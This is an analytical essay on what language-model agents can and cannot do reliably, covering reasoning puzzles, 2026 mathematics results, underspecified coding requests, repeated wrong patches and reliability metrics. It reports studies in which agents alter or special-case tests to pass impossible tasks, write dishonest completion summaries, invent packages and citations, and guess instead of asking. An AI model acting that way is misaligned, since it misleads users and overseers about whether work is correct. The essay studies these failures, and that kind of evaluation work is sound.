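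One study compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with counterparts that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

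Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The reply made two main objections. First, the models had to list every move, and the larger puzzles need more text than the models could produce. Second, the models had scored zero on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross under certain restrictions, and six or more pairs cannot do so with a boat for three. The reply also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

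The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about output limits explains only part of the collapse. If a move takes about ten tokens, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, and the models were already failing at ten disks. Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Their models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. The models did solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Those puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because they require a boat that holds at least four, and with that boat they can be solved by repeating the same few crossings.

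A collapse to zero doesn't necessarily mark a limit on reasoning, because small error rates compound over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 1,023 moves without an error in only about 36% of attempts, and it has practically no chance of completing a million. Yet in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also from 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a small model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They had ordinary software store the position, and they chose each move by a vote across repeated calls to the model. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that software can take over the tracking of state, but not whether the model could have found the strategy itself.

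In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, even though that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few worked examples of river crossings with more than two pairs, so the model had probably seen little of that puzzle in training.

### How far the task lies from training examples

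On this view, boilerplate is work that resembles many existing examples, and abstract reasoning is needed when there are no such examples to follow. Khlaaf and colleagues repeatedly saw this pattern in Codex, which could solve a problem with intricate timing if it was a common exercise and could write the standard code that loads a popular set of training images.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues directly tested whether models could apply the same skills under unfamiliar rules. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that models did well. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Other tasks used a variant of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. To check whether the models understood the new rule, the researchers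 also asked them simple questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

The four models Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. So the models had learned something more general than a list of answers, though much of their skill depended on the usual conditions. The drop in performance is a little less damning because people also make more mistakes in base 9, which Wu and colleagues discuss. But someone who understands addition can compensate by taking more time, and these models often couldn't.

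*GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, made smaller changes. It turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The strongest models' scores barely changed, while weaker models' scores fell more. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95.2% on the original benchmark and 94.9% on the new versions. The score of a model that accurate varies by about two points between sets of 100 questions by chance, so this difference is within the range expected from chance alone.

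Adding an irrelevant detail had a larger effect. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%, and the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 94.9% to 77.4%. The numbers in a school problem nearly always matter, so a model that relies on similar examples from its training would tend to use them all.

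All these models are obsolete, but the claim is still current. In September, kruer argued that models generalise well only close to the tasks they were trained on, and that small changes still lead to outright failure or to tricks that satisfy the grader. A good deal of experience with agents fits the point about failures and tricks. But the claim that models generalise well only close to their training tasks was already hard to defend, and it became harder to defend in the autumn.

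Distance from examples handles the four cases well. Near copies of the address form are common. Putting a lock around an invoice number is a textbook exercise, but the same bug in an unusual system may have no close precedent, which would explain why people hesitate over it. A new theorem or research direction may need an idea that nobody has written down. But this distance is hard to measure, because developers rarely disclose their training data, and even with the data, it isn't obvious how to judge how close two problems are. A base-9 sum looks almost the same as a base-10 sum but needs a different carry, and two proofs with no symbols in common can rest on the same idea. People may then be tempted to decide that a problem was close to the examples because a model solved it, which makes the definition impossible to refute.

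### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Results in mathematics can help separate abstract reasoning from boilerplate, because specialists can often tell whether an idea was already in the literature. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, finding it is easy, because guessing one value determines the values linked to it. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some assignment satisfies almost all the constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson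 reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication suggests that its system can do more than repeat its sources, because the result contradicts what many researchers expected. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October and a proof in November that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

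In the same month, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These results contradict the general claim that language models can't reason abstractly. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what models can never do, and the new construction for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for over twenty years is such a counterexample. The objection that the model recombined known techniques is weak, because human mathematicians do that too, and a definition of "recombining" broad enough to cover the Unique Games proof doesn't distinguish models from people. Human help is a stronger objection to the Riemann result, which had a human co-author.

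The proofs don't show how often models succeed. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate is remarkable for research problems but would be far too low for routine work such as processing invoices.

Abstract reasoning is most usefully defined as working out a result from general relations and constraints when no close example supplies it. Models can do abstract reasoning in this sense, so the rule that leaves all of it to people is out of date.

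### Whether anyone can check success quickly

A task is quick to check if some procedure can tell right results from wrong ones with far less work than it takes to produce a right one. This measure groups the four cases differently from the other three measures.

| | Address form | Invoice race condition | New theorem | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | Vague, but convention fills the gaps | Exact: no two invoices share a number | Exact | Vague, and deciding what counts as success is part of the task |
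| **Interacting state** | Little | A great deal | Varies with the proof | Little that anyone can list |
| **Distance from examples** | Very small | Small for textbook patterns, larger in unusual systems | Large if the proof needs a new idea | Usually large |
| **Quick check** | Mostly yes | Partly, since tests can miss the bad timing | Yes, if statement and proof are in a formal language | No, since results take months or years |

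Sorting tasks by whether a program can check the result groups the theorem with the address form and leaves the research direction on its own. This fails as a definition of abstract reasoning, because it would count a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as boilerplate. But it predicts what current models do well better than the other criteria do, and there are two good reasons to expect that. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning wherever a program can grade the attempts. After training, an automatic check also lets people discard the failures. A 9% success rate is useful if a program can pick out the sound proofs, but nearly useless if a reader needs a year to check each candidate.

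The race condition falls in between. A thousand test runs may never hit any of the four bad orders, since each step takes only microseconds. A tool that explores every order can determine whether a small program breaks the rule, but someone first has to describe both precisely enough for the tool.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest evaluation of public models on work relevant to AI research. METR wanted to measure how models perform when their work can't be checked quickly. Besides longer tasks for its measure of time horizons, it included several that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

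METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations from the design task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) agrees that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth adopting. The best model was borderline on this task in the same season that other models were settling famous conjectures.

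The evidence is thin because there are only a few judgement tasks, which Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". None of the designs was useful, but how bad that is depends on how many designs by competent people METR would adopt. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Opus 5.5 also used a dataset of conceptual arguments that came with ratings. If people supplied those ratings, a human scorer has the advantage of sharing their tastes, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right.

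Other evidence points the same way, though. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project tests agents on long, messy work. In it, agents built on leading models carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research, the models seldom improved on a step that was already strong.

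The gap seems well supported, but it is less certain that it is growing. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. But moving from clearly below the bar to just above it within a year is also quick progress, and there is no common scale for comparing the two rates.

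The gap does not show that models lack all judgement, either. A long proof involves many choices that no program can grade at the time, such as which intermediate result to attempt and which approach to abandon. The models that found these proofs made such choices well enough for some attempts to succeed. The laboratory head, by contrast, has no final check that would expose bad choices, and the direction not taken never produces results to compare.

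People can sometimes make an open-ended task checkable by choosing a way to measure success, as Anthropic did for its research agents. But choosing the measure is itself an open-ended task. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

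## Gaps in the instruction and wrong answers that look right

Ordinary programming also involves deciding what counts as success, because a request rarely lists everything the result must do. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls a request underspecified if it lacks information that even an expert would need to solve the task. The gap may be a missing detail, a phrase with several meanings or a contradiction. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from database queries. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. Another asks for countries in the Middle East, a region whose boundaries people draw differently. A third is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

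Gaps can be harder to spot than these. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a checkout that keeps timing out. The user tells an agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." At least three programs do that:

- One sends the charge again whenever an attempt times out.
- One asks the payment company whether the earlier charge went through, and sends another only if it didn't.
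- One sends the charge again under the same order number, so that the payment company can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

If timed-out requests never reach the payment company, the customer pays once under all three programs. But according to the logs, a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. In that case, a customer who owes $40 pays $80 under the simplest program and $40 under the other two.

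The way a model writes code does not make this choice visible. When it writes a loop that repeats the charge, it has in effect chosen the simplest program. In its closing message, the agent may report only that it added a retry module, which would be true of all three programs.

### Whether agents ask, and what asking gains

An agent could ask the user before choosing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this with 500 real bug reports that contained enough detail to fix the bugs. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer version of each report and also played a user who had the full version and could answer questions about it. The models being tested almost never asked questions without an explicit instruction to do so.

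Encouraging questions in the prompt helped some models. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the vague reports. When the prompt called questions critical to success, that fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any prompt. In a separate experiment that required questions, success on the vague reports rose by up to 74% compared with runs without questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on full reports.

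All those models are old. In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested four newer ones on 300 software and database tasks. Annotators had removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task, and agents could call a tool that supplied a missing detail if their question targeted it. Given all the details, the models solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, they solved between 1% and 9%. On database tasks, the range fell from 86–91% to 5–39%.

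This collapse happened partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task, so even a moderate chance of missing each one compounds. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, uncovered 61% of the gaps there. If it found each one independently, it would find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% of tasks it actually solved. The benchmark is also harsher than ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could rarely pass by guessing. In everyday programming, many unstated details have an obvious default, so guessing them does no harm.

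The timing of questions matters too. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the task description, it found 11% of the database gaps instead of 61%. Most of the gaps became apparent only when the agent inspected the database, so an agent that asks all its questions before doing so would miss many of them. Human clients seem to reveal more early on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied conversations between clients and freelancers on Upwork. On average, 69% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

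Li and colleagues also have the most recent figures on how much agents gain by asking questions. They turned 100 Upwork jobs, each worth at least $4,000, into tasks with an incomplete request and a simulated client who knew all the requirements. They told the agents to ask questions until they were ready to build the software, and then to build it without further help. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every acceptance test.

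| | No questions | Questions allowed | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The very low scores without questions probably exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because the acceptance tests depend on how the program is started and what its output looks like. Software that would have satisfied the client could fail because the agent chose a different output format.

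The agents didn't always use the client's answers correctly. Across nine models, they later misdescribed between 2.8% and 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, they described the requirement correctly but delivered code that failed its tests. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

The jump from 6% to 49% shows how much the answers help, but the agents had been instructed to ask questions and might not have asked unprompted. The simulated client also replied to every question, which a busy person might not do.

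### Requirements that the user doesn't know about

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. Someone who has never seen a duplicate charge may not know that a retry can cause one, although the payment logs would show it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

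To measure whether agents make such inferences, Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in software and research. Each task had five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, records or experiments, and the opening instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models met all five requirements on the first submission in 61% to 83% of tasks when given complete instructions, but in 3% to 28% when given the partial instruction. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

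A simulated user then reported what had gone wrong, such as an order charged twice, and the agent could try again. The agent had to work out the underlying rule from these reports. After four submissions, the models had met all the requirements in 23% to 63% of tasks. In some failed runs, the agent fixed only the reported case, so the rule could still be broken in others.

In many failures, the agent had the evidence and didn't act on it. In 25 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it replayed a past case and the output showed the violation, but no later edit fixed it. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried this with. Compared with telling agents to follow the instruction literally, telling them to treat it as evidence about what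 the user needs raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 points.

A model helped to build these tasks around hidden requirements, so the size of the drop depends on the design. The 56% figure comes from real sessions and better indicates how often gaps occur, though 100 sessions is a small sample. The two kinds of gap also need different remedies. Only the user can say what "quick" means in a question about pit stops, while an agent can learn about lost payment replies from the logs.

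### Five runs and five wrong patches

An agent fails silently when it fills a gap wrongly and doesn't say so. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured how often the same model repeatedly fails this way on the same task. Mehta took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, choosing ten from each of five projects. Four models attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. A run counted as submitted if the agent submitted a patch, and as resolved if the patch passed the project's tests.

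| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with a submitted patch** | 97% | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| **Runs that resolved the bug** | 65% | 44% | 50% | 18% |
| **Tasks with five patches, all wrong** | 7 | 19 | 4 | 33 |
| **Share of unresolved runs that fall on those tasks** | 40% | 68% | 16% | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but resolved the bug in fewer than half of them. Ranking the agents only by whether they finished would have put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Gemini's failures were also easier to see. On one task, it repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it hit the 250-step limit, which wasted money but would not be mistaken for a finished fix.

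GPT-5's failures were concentrated on particular tasks. If every run had failed independently with the average probability of 56%, all five patches would have been wrong on about three of the 50 tasks, but they were wrong on 19. On almost every task, a model succeeded in either all five runs or none, so a user who distrusted a wrong patch and ran the agent again would usually have got another wrong one.

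Mehta attributes this to repeated misreading. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of array into another type when a user added it to a table. The accepted fix removes the conversion in four lines. Claude misread the task as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning that the behaviour would change in future. It spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each of five runs, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps, also five times out of five. The misreading is understandable, since projects often publish such a warning before they change behaviour.

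Mehta also compared the text of the wrong patches and found that the five for one task were far more alike than patches for different tasks. This is limited evidence of shared reasoning, because two patches for the same bug usually touch the same files and use the same names, whatever reasoning led to them. The Astropy case is more convincing because the runs shared an identifiable wrong goal.

Two prompts meant to catch misreadings made almost no difference. One told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its strategy before editing. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The other told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test first. Its success rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, though the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. Results improved on three of the five projects and worsened on the other two, where Mehta thinks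 writing the test used up effort the agent needed for the fix. Both prompts are also unlikely to help much because an agent that has misread the bug will state the misreading or write a test for it.

In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix to ten tasks before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find that it no longer occurred and change nothing. All four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of their 50 runs. GPT-5 submitted an empty patch in 40% of its runs, and the other models rarely did. The bug report told the agents that something was broken, so some of these edits may have come from following a false instruction. But people also file outdated bug reports, and an agent that edits working code in response can introduce a bug.

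Newer models have replaced all four, and the older models' failure rates shouldn't be applied to current models. But the studies by Li and Liu and their colleagues suggest that newer models still produce plausible work that misses requirements.

### Misread intent, or a faulty test

An agent can produce wrong work that looks right by misreading what the user wants, inventing a fact, passing a test without solving the problem, or reporting work it hasn't done.

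Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, used the logs of 19 agents to look for the causes of failure across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They found 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though the accepted fix changed at most ten lines in one file and human annotators had estimated that each task would take an hour or less. The best agent still found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten.

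Mehtiyev and Assunção trace ten of the failures to fixes made at the wrong level of the program. One bug was in Matplotlib, a charting library that doubles a figure's resolution internally on some high-resolution screens. It also saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reopened a figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent edited four display-related files to try to prevent the doubling. The accepted three-line fix leaves the doubling alone and restores the original value when the figure is saved.

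Faulty tests may explain some of these apparent traps. Mehtiyev and Assunção label one failure "Issue's fix → Redesign", which suggests that the agent implemented the fix proposed in the bug report, while the maintainers had chosen a different design and the tests checked for it. If so, the agent did what the report asked but had no way to know about the maintainers' decision, which was reflected only in tests it couldn't see. A patch that fails such a test may still fix the reported bug.

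The same doubt applies to Mehta's results, but only to a limited extent. If a test rejected every reasonable patch, all four models would fail the task, and that happened on only eight of the 50. At least 11 of GPT-5's 19 repeated failures were therefore on tasks that another model solved at least once. A narrow test could still reject a valid patch from GPT-5 and accept another model's, so the true number of failures may be lower than 19, but faulty tests probably don't account for most of them. Mehta also concedes that test suites can be incomplete. An incomplete suite can pass a wrong patch, and the study counts that silent failure as a success.

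### Invented packages and citations

Language models also make false statements, such as naming a software package or citing a court case that doesn't exist. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in public indexes, and a model can write an instruction to install a package that nobody has published. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

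When a model invents a package name, trying to install the package usually produces an error, so the programmer finds out. But attackers can publish malicious code under names that models tend to invent. The installation then succeeds, and no error alerts the programmer to the mistake.

An invented legal citation has the same parts as a real one (the names of two parties, a volume, a page and a year) and produces no error message, so a reader can only discover that it is false by looking it up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing decisions ChatGPT had made up.

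Those models are obsolete, but current ones still guess, and some do so far more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It then takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to guess)

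*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November 2026, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain some of the spread but are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 4% and 59%.

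A higher guessing rate doesn't always mean more wrong answers overall. A model that knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the other ten gives about six wrong answers, while one that knows 40 and guesses on 11% of the other 60 gives about seven. The guessing rate matters most for hard questions, where the user is least able to judge the answer. The rate measures recall from memory, whereas an agent that can search a package index or a legal database can check a name before using it.

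### Tests altered to pass

An agent that can't make its code pass a test can instead change the test or write code that recognises it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often this happens by setting tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one version they altered a single expected result, so that a test might require 3 where the written description implies 2. In the other they kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions.

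GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests. Others special-cased them, writing code that checked for the exact test inputs and returned the expected values. For one pair of contradictory tests, GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted its calls and returned one answer on the first and another on the second.

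The contradictory tests give the cleaner measurement. An agent might reasonably take a single odd test as a sign of the project's intended behavior, and Claude Opus 4.1 justified one such solution as "backward compatibility". An agent can't use that justification when two tests require different results from the same input. The rate also varied with the type of task, and GPT-5's was only 2.9% on short programming problems with one altered result.

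Several changes to the setup reduced the rate:

- Stricter instructions brought GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, although agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- Read-only tests ruled out editing, while special-casing remained possible.
- A way to stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

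Later models still do this. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, which uses different problems. Both evaluations use tasks with no honest way to pass, and agents presumably cheat less when the tests are sound. But tests in real projects do go out of date, and an agent that special-cases an outdated test hides a conflict that somebody needed to resolve.

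### False reports of completion

An agent can also do the work badly and then describe it as complete. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models claimed success on fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after they were past recovery. In the rest, the agents kept going, for example by repairing something that wasn't the cause or by running checks that could no longer change the result. A long log or a large number of checks is therefore poor evidence that a claim of success is true.

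False reports have become much rarer in at least one developer's tests of its own models. Digital Applied (2026), in a digest of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it. The drop in dishonest summaries is so large that it probably reflects training aimed at this behaviour.

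This progress doesn't help when an agent misreads what the user wants. The failures in the summary test were in the log, so a truthful summary would mention them. But nothing in the log for the Astropy case contradicted the agent's reading of the task. A truthful report would have said that the agent had added the warning, and a user who skimmed it could easily have accepted the patch.

### Why guessing pays

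Under common scoring methods, guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Coding benchmarks usually work the same way, since an empty patch scores the same as a wrong one. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement also scores the same as one that asks about it.

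A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering is worthwhile only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a nine-point penalty, the threshold rises to 90%. The right penalty depends on the work. It should be higher for a tax rule, where a wrong guess may cost a firm far more than the patch was worth, than for the colour of a button, where a wrong guess wastes a minute.

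Asking a question can be treated in the same way. Suppose a question costs q points of the user's time and the answer makes success certain. The agent then expects 1 − q points if it asks, which beats acting at once when

q < (1 − p)(1 + c).

If an agent is 90% likely to be right and wrong answers carry no penalty, a question is worth asking only if asking it reduces the value of the task by less than a tenth. If the penalty is nine times the value of the task, a question is worth asking even if it uses up almost all of that value. A benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers therefore favours agents that seldom ask, even if many of its users would want them to ask.

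Training can build the same preference into the model. In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If questions and empty patches never earn a reward, while guesses sometimes do, training favours guesses. A faulty test in the training material is worse, because it rewards only attempts that special-case it or otherwise get around it. Earlier training probably contributes too, because models learn from large amounts of finished code, which rarely contains the questions its programmers asked while writing it.

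Different rewards can produce different habits. Trinh and colleagues trained a model of 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, with a reward based on the quality of its questions. The reward combined precision, the share of questions that targeted a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolved:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything scores poorly on this measure. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work. The low guessing rates of the Gemini 4 models also suggest that a language model can be strong without guessing often.

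Training that rewards or penalizes a model for asking questions works best when the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. If the model gives two readings of a request similar probability, training can teach it to ask which one the user means. On the Astropy task, two models settled on the same wrong reading in all ten of their runs, so they may have given other readings too little probability for such training to help much.

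## Why average accuracy does not measure reliability

A benchmark score is usually an average, the share of tasks an agent gets right, and doesn't show how the failures are spread. Agents with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how much a user can depend on them. Suppose the firm with the bookkeeping program tries two agents on 100 recurring jobs, and each gets 80% right. The steady agent always solves the same 80 jobs and always fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an independent 80% chance of solving any job on each attempt. The firm then picks one job at random and runs it in five successive months. The steady agent succeeds all five times with probability 0.80, the chance that the job is one of its 80. The erratic agent does so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

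Researchers have two measures that tell such agents apart. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries at the same task, and pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

With five tries, the steady agent scores 80% on both measures. The erratic agent scores 99.97% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5. These are the extremes for an accuracy of 80%, so an agent with that accuracy could have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%.

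Pass@k matters to a user who can pick out the good attempt. Codex's 70.2% was a pass@100 score, with 100 attempts per problem. Pass^k matters when every result takes effect.

The steady agent isn't always the better choice. If the firm has a sound test, it can rerun the erratic agent until something passes, which will nearly always happen within five tries. Rerunning the steady agent on one of the 20 jobs it fails produces another failure, as with the repeated wrong patches that Mehta recorded, but the firm can find out which jobs those are and give them to a person. If a piece of work consists of five different jobs picked at random, all of which must succeed, either agent finishes it about 33% of the time.

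### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Aviation and nuclear engineers have long treated reliability as separate from average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents and divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time it is given the same task. Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rewords the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often it breaks the rules of the job and how much harm results.

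The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all have since been superseded. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. Neither is a software-engineering benchmark, so the results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

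Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model had that setting. Further runs used five rewordings of each request, tool faults injected with a probability of 20%, and data with renamed or reformatted fields. The researchers' measure of outcome consistency is

C = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if all its runs end the same way, and close to 0 if they split about evenly. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent, with p = 0.8 everywhere, scores 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, which is deliberate, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy.

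Measuring consistency over only five runs overstates it somewhat. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would have a true consistency of zero, but it would score 0.2 on average because five tosses can't split evenly. The erratic agent would score about 0.49. Even with these inflated scores, outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest did not reliably beat the older ones on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

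The other parts of reliability changed unevenly. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many still had trouble when someone rephrased a request, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The newest models handled rephrasing modestly better and followed rules, such as checking a customer's identity, far more often. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

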